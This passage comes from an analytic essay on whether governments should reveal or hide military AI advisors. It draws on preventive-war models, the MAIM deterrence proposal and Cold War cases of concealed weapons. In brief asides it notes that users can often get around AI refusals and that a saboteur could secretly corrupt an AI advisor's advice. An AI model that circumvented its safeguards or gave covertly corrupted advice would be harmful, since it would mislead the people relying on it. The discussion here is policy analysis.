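The leader may also be tempted to attack. Suppose its chance of winning is 0.8 now and will fall to 0.5 when the rival's advisors catch up. By the same arithmetic, even if the rival gave it the whole prize today, the leader would do better by fighting if more than one later period counted. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and judge war unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Disclosure could therefore be dangerous because, by helping the rival catch up, it would shorten the leader's period of superiority and give the leader more reason to exploit it while it lasts.

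### Visible and hidden build-ups

The worked case takes the shift in power as given, but Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If rivals can see that choice perfectly, the government knows that a build-up would bring on a preventive war, so it doesn't start building. If they can't, it may be tempted to build in secret and confront them with the result, so rivals may attack on suspicion alone. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* therefore concludes that preventive war over a chosen build-up requires uncertainty about whether the build-up is happening.

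Transparency keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's model because the government can stop its own build-up and does so. In the worked case, the leader cannot stop its own growth, and better information leads to war. Transparency of this kind therefore doesn't help a state that wants both the advantage and peace. Inspectors who arrive before a government trains a new military advisor give it a reason to hold back, but a demonstration of the finished advisor comes too late for that.

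AI only partly fits the model. A government decides whether to build a secret advisor for its generals, and the threat of attack might dissuade it. But companies do much of the underlying research for commercial reasons, and a threat against their government may not stop them. To that extent, AI progress is more like economic growth than a missile programme.

Perfect visibility is also hard to achieve. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks companies and countries can make informed estimates of how much computing power others have. It is much harder to tell who really controls it, what they use it for, and whether they have found methods that get more out of the same chips. A rival might therefore see a large build-up of data centres without knowing whether they served a strategic advisor or a shopping app. In the worked case, partial knowledge like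 this could easily leave the rival's estimate above 0.2, the level at which it attacks.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argued that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

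MAIM resembles Debs and Monteiro's case of a visible build-up, where the threat of attack works so well that nobody has to carry it out. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) doubts that the necessary visibility exists. He finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. He also finds the threat hard to believe, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

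These are strong objections to MAIM as a deliberate policy, but they don't rule out attacks. If Debs and Monteiro are right, poor intelligence leads states to attack on suspicion. A state that demonstrated its AI advisors in public would give its rival some of the missing intelligence. The demonstration might also supply the missing threshold, if the rival took a particular feat, such as an advisor outplanning the state's best officers in an exercise, as a sign that it had to act.

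Small attacks are more plausible than a bombing campaign. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither country has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Mueller notes that a cyberattack or sabotage can have very little downside for the attacker, and that the threat of retaliation is a poor deterrent if the attacker expects to escape blame. Attacks small enough to hide may achieve less, but a saboteur who could secretly corrupt an AI advisor's advice might do more damage than one who destroyed the advisor, because leaders would keep following the advice.

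China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control what a private American company had built. A rival with this strategy would be more likely to respond to a demonstration with espionage than with force.

### What nuclear weapons prevent

James Fearon's contribution to the Perry World House collection gives the strongest reason to think major preventive wars over AI are unlikely. He argues that even very advanced AI won't free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, and nobody could test it beforehand. The target could make such a strike harder by using decoys, hiding submarines, or cutting its command systems off from outside networks.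 If missile defences became nearly perfect, the target could smuggle warheads into the attacker's country instead.

Nuclear weapons change the worked case in two ways. They make war more damaging. If war reduced the rival's payoff by 0.5 per period instead of 0.1, an even chance of winning would be worth nothing to it and it would not attack. Nuclear weapons also limit how far the rival's position can fall, because a country that can destroy some of the leader's cities can resist extortion over its vital interests, however good the leader's advisors are. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose nuclear programme the United States has failed to stop despite having thousands more warheads.

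Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so resolve matters at least as much as conventional strength. An advisor that could judge how much risk the other side would accept might be very valuable. Fearon doesn't consider this possibility, and he doubts that anyone could tell whether AI had made military forecasts better or just more misleading, since the events that matter most have no real test data. He adds that if a general chose a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, the choice would be unpredictable, at least until the order went out.

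His argument covers conquest and disarming strikes better than smaller disputes. He accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power in some cases. He also accepts that fear of a first strike could make an intense crisis more dangerous, although he thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely. AI advisors would probably make the most difference in smaller disputes, where nuclear threats are less convincing.

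### Clarity, belief and disbelief

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks uncertainty causes more danger than AI's actual power. She considers the period before AGI arrives the riskiest, because states can only guess at one another's capabilities and intentions. She would shorten that period by developing AI faster and more openly. Outsiders would see test results and signs of how much computing power went into training, but governments would not have to publish their models.

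Kreps comes closer than most writers on AGI to describing an AI advisor. She imagines systems that trace how sanctions would affect an economy or how a rival would read a military move, and she hopes governments would compare results through common protocols. If they did, the better-advised state would give up some of its advantage. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could put itself at a disadvantage.

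Her proposal works best when the states are close in capability. If test results show that two countries are roughly level, each has less reason to fear a sudden jump by the other. If the results show one country pulling ahead, the other learns the same fact that drove the rival to attack in the worked example. More openness corrects mistakes about strength, but it cannot make the leader's promises more binding.

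Mueller, by contrast, cares less about whether beliefs are accurate than about what they lead governments to do. An AI-enabled first strike might be impossible, but a government that expected one could still attack to prevent it. He advises the leading country to avoid exaggerating AI's military potential when its rival is insecure. But he admits that the US government has little say in how AI is portrayed compared with companies that want to attract investment. Foreign governments may also interpret a company's announcement as a message from the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power.

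Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to dismiss it as science fiction. They say this complacency may lower the risk of preventive war, but may also lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. The newsletter Import AI finds a similar dilemma in RAND's research on preventive attack. Explaining powerful AI to leaders seems responsible, but they are more likely to attack if they believe in it.

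A rival's disbelief is unreliable protection against preventive attack, because a single convincing demonstration could end it. Disbelief also doesn't reduce the risk that the rival will underestimate the leader and start an ordinary war. Peace would be safest if the rival believed the leader was strong now but doubted it would get much stronger. Both beliefs are hard to produce at once, because evidence that AI advisors have improved a great deal also suggests that they can improve further.

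### Making a strike less useful

A leading state can also make a preventive attack less likely to succeed. Suppose that stopping the leader's progress would be worth 0.3 per period to the rival over ten periods, for a total of 3, and that retaliation would reduce the rival's payoff by 1.5. The attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%. The leader could lower the attack's chance of success by spreading its computing power over more sites or keeping spare capacity in allied countries.

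*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy based on resilience, in which the United States would make its AI industry better able to survive attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. It draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, so it doesn't depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down.

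Resilience would help the weaker side too. If the rival could counter most of what the leader's advisors made possible, its chance of winning might fall only from 0.5 to 0.45. Even if the drop were sudden, the rival would then prefer peace if it received the whole prize today, unless more than twelve later periods counted. The leader might therefore be safer facing a rival with good defences, although the leader would lose much of its advantage.

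In his earlier essay, Mueller says that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to other countries. But they can be expensive, and an attacker can target whichever weak point remains. A leader that announces its advantage and only then starts hardening its data centres may also give the rival another reason to attack before the work is finished. It would be better to finish the work before any demonstration.

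Making AI facilities resilient conflicts with the idea of reassuring rivals by leaving them exposed, so that rivals can punish the leader if it misbehaves. As Mueller notes, a country cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability. Exposure would reassure a rival only if the rival believed it could do enough damage, and this would be hard to arrange because there are so many American facilities and private owners.

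### Pairing strength with restraint

A leader might instead show that it is strong and that it will not use its strength to ruin its rival. Patell and Guest, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, note that deterrence needs both a credible threat if the adversary attacks and credible restraint if it doesn't. Their paper is about how the United States could make restraint believable, by which they mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made that easy. They don't recommend a display of power.

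They identify two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a state's behaviour today is little guide to what it would do with vastly more power, and a penalty that seems heavy now might seem trivial to a much richer country. The type-shift problem is that the state's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

In one formal model, a state sends a signal of restraint and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Suppose each side would lose 2 in a preventive war, and an aggressive state would gain 5 from exploiting the advantage while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival can't tell which type of state it faces just by seeing it spend money to show goodwill. A restrained state would pay up to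 2 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 7, because it would also be buying the chance to exploit its rival later.

A public promise can do better, because the state is penalized only if it breaks the promise. If that penalty were at least 5, even an aggressive state would keep its word, and the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of state it faced. Ordinary promises are unlikely to carry such a penalty. Voters may not punish a leader for betraying an adversary, especially if their own country gains by it, and foreign governments may have little power left to punish the state. The penalty for breaking a private assurance is even smaller. Patell and Guest still see some value in continuing diplomacy, because repeated contact gives the rival evidence about whether intentions have changed.

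That evidence matters because the rival may not tolerate much risk. In the model, the rival holds back only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no greater than the harm of a preventive war divided by the harm of being exploited. It would attack at any chance above 10% if exploitation would be ten times as bad as the war, and at any chance above 50% if exploitation would be twice as bad. A government with somewhat better AI advisors should therefore find it much easier to reassure its rival than one that seems about to dominate the world.

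Patell and Guest are more hopeful about real adversaries, who may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. It sees a 7.5% risk of disaster, which is below the 10% at which it would attack. If a spectacular demonstration raised the first two chances to 0.9, the risk would rise to about 24%. To bring it back under 10%, the leader would have to persuade the rival that the chance of hostile use was about 0.12 instead of 0.3. A display that leaves the rival unsure how far the advantage goes would require much less reassurance.

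Stronger guarantees are mostly theoretical. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This might suit commercial computing, but a government would be unlikely to run an advisor that handles its secret intelligence on such chips. The United States could also train its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But users can often get around such refusals, and the rival would still have to rule out a secret second system without them. These arrangements might not have to be permanent, since a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does.

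Patell and Guest suggest closer congressional oversight of secret American weapons programmes that use AI, and a pledge to use the weapons only against aggression. They warn that adversaries could infer from these steps that new weapons are on the way, which would create some risk of the preventive attack the steps are meant to avoid. They expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because a change in procedure is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming.

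## Historical cases of weapons shown, hidden or left in doubt

Governments have often had to choose between showing a weapon and hiding it. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) offers the main theory of how they choose. It deals with clandestine capabilities in long peacetime competitions, in which a government has years to benefit from looking strong.

### When governments reveal a secret weapon

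According to Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal*, most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. That is often true in a crisis, when a government may soon need its secrets in battle. In a long peace, it may never need them, and it can give up some of their military value to gain political influence. Green and Long expect a government to reveal a capability when it has substitutes and when it doubts that its rival can respond quickly.

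Either condition can make showing a weapon the better choice, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a secret weapon will stay useful for 15 years and its value in a possible war is 2 points a year. Showing it would add 1.5 points a year in political influence, but the weapon would become worthless once the rival found a countermeasure. Hiding it is worth 15 × 2 = 30 points. If the rival needs ten years to respond, showing it is worth more, at 10 × 3.5 = 35. If the rival needs only two years, showing it is worth just 7. But if the government then has an equally good secret replacement for the other 13 years, the total rises to 7 + 26 = 33, which again exceeds the value of hiding it.

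In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, gave the department's slogan for this trade-off: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." The slogan leaves open which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal. In a 2017 essay, Green and Long suggested a rule for choosing, which they think may explain why Washington released intercepted Soviet messages after the shootdown of a Korean airliner in 1983.

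Secrecy also has practical drawbacks. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) points out that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe how, even in classified war games, many players learn only that a secret capability exists and supposedly works. One war gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". This problem could be especially serious for an AI advisor, because leaders and officers need to consult it often to learn when to trust it. A government that kept its best advisor secret by letting only a few people use it would lose much of the benefit.

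### Tracking Soviet submarines

During the Cold War the United States learned to follow the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by Long and Green, explains how. At a certain depth, sound can travel very far through the ocean because the water above and below keeps bending it back, so American microphones on the sea floor could detect submarines hundreds of miles away. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The microphones' detections showed roughly where to search, and American submarines could then follow a Soviet submarine, sometimes for its whole patrol. They followed so closely that at least three collisions occurred in 1970 alone.

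The United States kept its success in tracking Soviet submarines secret, as the theory predicts. It had no obvious substitute for this capability, and the Soviet Union could respond by building quieter submarines. But from about 1968 until his arrest in 1985, John Walker, who had been a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union material that let it read American naval messages. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers* compares intelligence of this kind with the British codebreaking that helped defeat German submarines in the Second World War.

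The Soviet Navy changed its submarines and how it used them, according to *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2003). In 1973 it began deploying submarines whose missiles could reach the United States from Arctic waters near home, where other Soviet forces could protect them. It moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to guard older missile submarines on patrol. It also made its submarines quieter. The Victor III, first deployed in 1978, was harder to hear than the US Navy had expected, and by the mid-1980s the Akula was about as quiet as many American submarines.

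It's hard to say how much of this Walker caused. Green and Long believe his spying confirmed American fears, and that the United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track submarines. But longer-range missiles would have been attractive anyway, and Holmes attributes the retreat to home waters partly to an old Soviet preference for defence.

The Soviet response was also much slower than American experts had feared. Cote reports that they had been expecting quiet submarines for about twenty years when, in 1976, a new class still turned out to be loud. Walker had been spying for about eight years by then, but knowing that American submarines could hear theirs didn't give the Soviets the means to make them quieter. They needed better ways to isolate noisy machinery, and advanced milling machines from the Japanese company Toshiba to make quieter propellers. The theory depends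 on how quickly a government expects its rival to respond, which the American experts misjudged. A government deciding whether to show its AI advisors would face a similar problem, because a rival that learned the method might still lack the chips or data to use it.

By the 1980s the US Navy had become more open. In 1986 its chief, Admiral James Watkins, publicly described plans to send submarines into Soviet home waters to hunt missile submarines. This also fits the theory, because the Soviets had already learned a great deal from Walker, which made secrecy less valuable, and the Navy was adding new sensors. Watkins did not explain how American submarines would find their targets.

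It is unclear whether his openness reduced the risk of war. Cote thinks the strategy may have kept Soviet ships at home, but notes that Soviet decisions are poorly documented. The strategy also threatened weapons that Soviet leaders relied on for retaliation, which could have given them a reason to use those weapons early in a crisis.

### CANOPY WING

According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Green and Long consider it an easy case for concealment because it would have been very valuable in war and the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the flaws it exploited. The Soviets may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

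As with submarine tracking, a spy may have given the secret away. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989), citing the New York Times, reported that James Hall, an American army warrant officer, had rendered useless a programme that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and was meant to exploit weak links in Soviet communications. The article didn't name the programme, but the description fits CANOPY WING. If it was CANOPY WING, the United States got no deterrence from the programme while it was secret and also lost its military value.

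Governments should allow for such losses when they estimate the value of a secret. In the numerical example, if there were a one-in-ten chance each year that a spy would make the weapon worthless, fifteen years of concealment would be worth about 16 on average, instead of 30. That is still more than the 7 from showing the weapon to a fast-moving rival, but by a much smaller margin.

Another possible reason to hide CANOPY WING was that Soviet leaders would have had more reason to strike first in a crisis if they had believed they might lose the ability to order retaliation. Green and Long's two conditions help explain what a government will do to get the most from its weapons, but they don't settle whether its choice makes war less likely.

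### When rivals copy

A rival that can't counter a weapon may still be able to copy it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raise this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long. Copying can do more harm than a countermeasure because it gives the rival a new weapon, and other countries may copy it too.

The theory can account for part of this objection by treating copying as one way a rival might respond. A country without the engineers to counter a weapon will often be unable to copy it either. Third countries are harder to include, because a government that thinks only about its main rival may reveal something a future enemy can use.

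A case from the Second World War shows how hard it can be to judge the risk that a rival will copy a weapon once it is revealed. Lewis (1989), *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a RAND note prepared for the US Air Force, describes the case. Britain discovered early in the war that its bombers could confuse German radar by dropping strips of metal foil, but it hesitated to use the trick because Germany might copy it and bomb England more easily. Germany had already invented it and was holding it back for the same reason. Britain finally used it over Hamburg in July 1943.

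Copying may be a greater danger for AI advisors than for submarines or aircraft, because software costs little to reproduce once someone knows how to build it. But a government may also be guarding an idea its rival already has, as with the foil.

### Stealth aircraft as a partial demonstration

Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that make them hard for radar to detect. The United States showed the Soviet Union that this technology worked while allegedly misleading it about how it worked. Green and Long present this as a way to get some deterrence from a secret without giving the secret away.

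The deception depended on knowing what the Soviets wanted to find out. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, papers that revealed most of the KGB's efforts to gather Western technology. The United States could use it to plant false information where Soviet spies were looking. One of the main planners of the CIA's campaign, citing unclassified sources, says that the Pentagon supplied misleading material about stealth aircraft, among other things. In 1986 an American air force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché seeking information on stealth. In late 1988 the government released a photograph of the F-117 attack aircraft and put the B-2 bomber on public display.

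A CIA assessment that year found that knowing about stealth had helped the Soviets anticipate future threats and had possibly focused their research on detecting stealth aircraft. But it found no evidence that they had a working countermeasure. The disclosures had therefore done some harm, but the United States still had its advantage.

This is the most encouraging case for partial demonstrations, but Green and Long say only that the disclosures may have strengthened deterrence, and they cite no Soviet decision that stealth changed. The deception also may not fully explain why the Soviet Union lacked a countermeasure. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published some of the mathematics behind stealth in 1962. The Soviet Union therefore already had part of the theory, which suggests that stealth was difficult to counter.

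A government could try something similar with an AI advisor. It could publish impressive forecasts and hint that they came from a secret source when they really came from a new training method. The trick would work only if the government knew what its rival already believed. If the rival discovered the lie, it might also doubt the forecasts.

### Making a rival spend badly

A government can also reveal a weapon to influence how its rival spends money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) argues that the United States should do this more deliberately. It might show off a technological dead end in the hope that a competitor will pursue it, or reveal a weapon that is becoming obsolete to get some last use out of it. Before revealing a capability, he would have the United States consider how much the competitor cares about it and how the competitor's bureaucracy is likely to react. It would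 also consider how quickly and at what cost the competitor could find a countermeasure, and how soon the United States could take the next step.

War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure*, a shorter version of the argument, counts the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 among the American successes. Lewis gives an earlier example, the American B-70, a fast bomber designed to fly very high. The Soviet Union responded with two expensive programmes, the SA-5 missile and the MiG-25 fighter. The United States then chose to rely on low-flying bombers, which neither was well suited to stop. However, the B-70 was a real project that Washington had never hidden. The case shows that a visible weapon can lead a rival to spend badly, but not that a government can plan this.

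The same thing happened to American submarine crews before the Second World War. They overestimated new methods of detecting submarines, so they trained to attack from as far away as possible and adopted a magnetic trigger for their torpedoes. Early in the war against Japan, they sank few ships and missed many chances. When they learned the danger was smaller than they thought, they moved closer and did much better. Exaggerated fear of an AI advisor could similarly make a rival's commanders too cautious, or lead them to abandon tactics that still worked.

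A rival that spends badly becomes weaker, but not necessarily less likely to fight. Mahnken suggests making competitors worry about the safety of their nuclear weapons, so that they spend more on protecting those weapons and less on conventional forces. Better protection might eventually make everyone safer, but the worry could be dangerous in the meantime. In the early 1980s, Soviet officials and much of the public voiced fears of an American nuclear attack. A study published by the CIA (1997) suggests that Moscow was reacting partly to American-led naval and air operations near its borders, some of which were psychological warfare.

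The strategy may also suit AI poorly. A surface-to-air missile designed to stop one type of bomber is of limited use against another, but a rival that buys chips to copy a useless AI advisor can later use them to run a better one.

### Why showing a weapon rarely stops a crisis

Lewis starts from the worry raised in the bargaining examples, that the better the United States hid its weapons, the more the Soviet Union might overestimate its chances in a war. He considers whether Washington could stop a crisis by suddenly revealing a hidden weapon, and concludes that the benefits would seldom, if ever, outweigh the drawbacks.

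He sets four requirements for such a weapon:

1. It must be so unusual that the rival couldn't have predicted it. Most weapons fail this test because development and training give signs of them years in advance.
2. It must be important enough to shake the rival's leaders. Most new weapons only make an existing task easier, and the rival already has ways to interfere with that task. If the Soviets couldn't shoot down stealth aircraft, for instance, they could put more effort into attacking their bases.
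3. The secret must be intact. If the rival has already discovered the weapon and countered it, revealing it could do more harm than good.
4. The effect on the rival must be predictable. New weapons often disappoint, as strategic bombing did early in the Second World War, after many people had expected it to defeat a country quickly.

Lewis thinks the atomic bomb is probably the only modern weapon that comes close to meeting all four. An AI advisor would have trouble meeting the first, because every major government expects AI to improve, and the last, because the rival could dispute the evidence of its quality. But his analysis applies less directly to advisors than to weapons, because he deals mainly with what he calls "gadgets" and sets aside plans and strategic aims, which an advisor would help produce.

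Even a weapon that met the requirements might not end a crisis. Lewis gives three reasons, the first being that it is hard to reach the people who decide. Technical specialists are the most likely to understand a new weapon, but their warnings must pass through a bureaucracy that often exaggerates threats to win funding, so leaders may discount them. Leaders may also hide their reaction, as Stalin did when he pretended that the American atomic bomb didn't impress him. Leaders who use AI themselves might more easily understand a claim about an AI advisor, but they might also wrongly assume they already know what such systems can do.

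Another reason is that countries usually enter crises over political disputes, which a new weapon doesn't settle. Lewis argues that the military balance measures a competition without explaining why the two sides are competing. In the bargaining examples, the rival fights because it misjudges the odds, so learning the true odds brings peace. But if its leaders think that backing down would be politically intolerable, they may fight even when they know the odds.

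The last reason is that the rivalry will probably continue even if the crisis ends. The rival will look for countermeasures, copy the weapon or find another strategy, and the dispute may return when the rival is better prepared. If the weapon is frightening enough, the rival might strike before the owner can use it.

### An atomic bomb in the 1930s

Lewis illustrates these problems by imagining that the United States secretly built the atomic bomb in the 1930s and lent a few to Britain before the Munich conference of 1938. British diplomats hint at secret weapons, but Hitler doesn't believe them and invades Czechoslovakia and Poland anyway. A British committee then considers how to convince him.

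The committee first considers sharing some of the physics behind the bomb with German scientists. The Germans probably know too much already to be impressed, and the physics wouldn't prove that Britain had a working weapon. Revealing a design trick that the Germans hadn't yet discovered would be more convincing, but it might also give them what they need to finish their own bomb.

The committee then considers exploding a bomb in a remote place. If the bomb failed, Britain would be in serious trouble. If it worked, the Germans might still doubt that British aircraft could deliver one in combat, and might see the choice of an empty target as a sign that Britain was afraid to fight. So the committee considers bombing a real German target. The German air force might then persuade Hitler that it could shoot down most of the bombers, and Britain has only a few bombs. Many Americans might also be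 appalled by an apparently unprovoked attack.

Britain began by looking for a way to prevent war and is now considering whether to start one. Even if Hitler backed down, Germany would still build its own bomb, and a later war might be much worse.

The story is a useful warning that a demonstration can escalate, because each more convincing step reveals more or is more violent. But Lewis assumes from the start that the two sides' interests can't be reconciled, and Hitler is an unusually hard case for deterrence. A government that mainly wanted to avoid losing a war might have responded very differently. Lewis admits that readers can object to how the story unfolds.

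He also accepts that a sudden revelation could work better in a limited dispute, where leaders have time to think and can retreat without humiliation. But he doubts whether winning a small dispute would be worth giving up an important secret. Jensen and colleagues are more hopeful about crises in which a rival fails to realise how strong its opponent is. They agree with him that the rival's leaders must notice and understand the demonstration, and disagree mainly about how often this would happen.

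### Occasional surprises in peacetime

Lewis sees more promise in revealing weapons before a crisis. After a few surprises, Soviet planners might start to wonder what else they had missed. Soviet leaders might then trust the planners' estimates less and be less willing to treat an attack as the least risky option. The United States would only have to make those leaders less sure of winning a war, not prove that it would win one itself.

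Lewis considers a steady programme of small disclosures but doubts the government could manage it. Officials would need to know in detail what the Soviets already believed, and several agencies would have to agree on what to reveal. If the Soviets noticed the pattern, they might dismiss every disclosure as manipulation and even start to underestimate the weapons they had heard about. He prefers occasional disclosures when an opportunity arises, especially after a leak has already done some of the damage.

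Some of his suggestions would suit AI advisors well. He imagines a small, very powerful computer that would make submarines much easier to find. The government could demonstrate it on a civilian scientific problem and let Soviet experts work out what else it could do. A state could similarly enter its AI advisor in a public forecasting competition on economics or disease, without revealing how it would use the advisor in a war.

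Lewis also points out that a government loses less by revealing a weapon near the end of its useful life. If a rival realises the weapon is nearly obsolete, it may worry about what has replaced it. A government might therefore publish the past forecasts of an AI advisor it had just retired. But a rival with little other information might mistake the old system for the government's best one and feel reassured.

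Uncertainty can also make a rival more dangerous. Lewis expects military planners to be cautious when they are unsure, but cautious planners may also assume the worst about the other side's intentions. In Debs and Monteiro's model, suspicion of a hidden build-up can be enough to cause a preventive strike. Lewis's peacetime surprises therefore seem safest when the rival is considering an optional attack, and most dangerous when it already fears it is running out of time to act.

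### Israel and Iraq

Baliga and Sjöström modelled ambiguity about weapons with Israel and Iraq in mind. Israel's policy of ambiguity has lasted for more than half a century, while Iraq's ended in an invasion.

Israel built a nuclear reactor at Dimona with French help and, by most accounts, had its first crude bombs by the war of June 1967. It has never confirmed this. Its leaders say Israel won't be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding under which Washington stopped pressing for inspections and Israel kept quiet about its weapons. The Israeli government didn't change its position even when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986.

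Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after its defeat in 1991 the United Nations required it to disarm. It secretly destroyed much of its stock that summer but couldn't later prove how much, and it hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. By 2002 Iraq was saying, correctly, that it had no such weapons left. The American government didn't believe it and invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no militarily significant stocks. In 2004 Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to his keeping inspectors out.

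Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, but few governments doubt that it has them, so they can expect retaliation if they threaten its survival. This makes its policy closer to a partial demonstration than to real ambiguity. Iraq, by contrast, left others unsure whether it had weapons of mass destruction, and it had none to use when the United States attacked.

Timing also mattered. Israel was most exposed before its weapons were ready, and Egyptian aircraft flew over its reactor at Dimona in May 1967. Once Israel had bombs, attacking the reactor could no longer disarm it. In 2003, Iraq seemed weak but likely to become more dangerous, and American leaders argued for acting before it acquired nuclear weapons. Israel had used similar reasoning when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

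Israel also had the support of the United States, which preferred that it stay silent about its nuclear weapons. Israel had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty did not require it to open Dimona to inspectors. Iraq faced a hostile United States and had to prove that it had disarmed. Its earlier lies made its later denials hard to believe, and the doubts about its weapons that might have restrained Iran helped Washington make the case for war.

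Ambiguity didn't bring Israel peace, however. Egypt and Syria attacked it in 1973, and Iraq fired missiles at its cities in 1991. Better information might not have prevented the invasion of Iraq, either. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time the invasion began, although they still had unanswered questions. American leaders may have been too suspicious for any inspection to satisfy them, or they may have wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

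A state with excellent AI advisors and nuclear weapons would be in a position more like Israel's, because its rivals would already suspect the advantage and have good reason not to attack. A weaker country that let others believe in an AI breakthrough it didn't have would be taking a risk more like Iraq's. The bluff might make a neighbour more cautious, but it might also convince a stronger country to act before the supposed breakthrough could have an effect.

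### Cases missing from the record

Jensen and colleagues warn that the historical record is uneven and often suffers from sampling bias because states hide some weapons and exaggerate others (reposted by The Republic of Agora, 2024). They rely on formal models partly for this reason.

The best-known secrets are often those that were exposed, while many successful ones may still be classified. Outsiders know about the tracking of Soviet submarines and the alleged CANOPY WING programme partly because of spies. The first effective nerve gases, which German scientists developed in the late 1930s, might also have stayed secret for much longer if Germany had not lost the war. Lewis says that Germany hid them because other countries might have seen a threat and used chemical weapons first.

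If Green and Long are right, governments tend to reveal weapons that a rival can't counter quickly or that the government can replace. The historical record would then make disclosure look safer than it would be for a typical secret. The success of stealth is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Washington had revealed CANOPY WING.

Deterrence is even harder to observe, because when no attack comes, the rival may never have planned one. Most of the detailed cases also come from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ended without a direct war. The two governments hid some weapons, showed others and lied about a few, and nobody can test which of those choices helped keep the peace.

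## Historical cases of intelligence advantages made public

In some ways an AI advisor is more like good intelligence than a stealth aircraft. The advisor and the intelligence both help a government use its existing forces better, and proving that it has either advantage may weaken that advantage. For example, a government that quotes a rival's secret message shows that it can read the rival's codes, and the rival can then change them.

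An AI advisor's judgement is harder to verify than an intercepted message. A message shows a fact, such as what a minister ordered on a certain day, and others can often confirm it. An advisor judges what a rival intends or which plan will work, which nobody can confirm until later, if at all. Rivals may also find it harder to deprive an advisor of information. They can stop a codebreaker from reading their messages overnight by changing their codes, but an advisor that reasons from speeches and troop movements could still use those.

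Governments have seldom published secrets mainly to deter anyone. Britain in 1917 and 1927 and the United States in 1983 published them mostly to persuade allies, legislators or the public. But before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States published intelligence partly to prevent the attack, so that case is the most useful here.

### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a secret telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the First World War. Germany would support Mexico in reconquering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, intercepted the telegram and read most of it.

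Britain badly wanted the United States as an ally, but sharing the Zimmermann telegram could expose Room 40. According to *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), from the British government's history blog, wartime officials cared more about protecting their sources than using the information. The telegram had also travelled through the American embassy in Berlin, so honestly explaining how Britain got it would have revealed that Britain was reading American messages.

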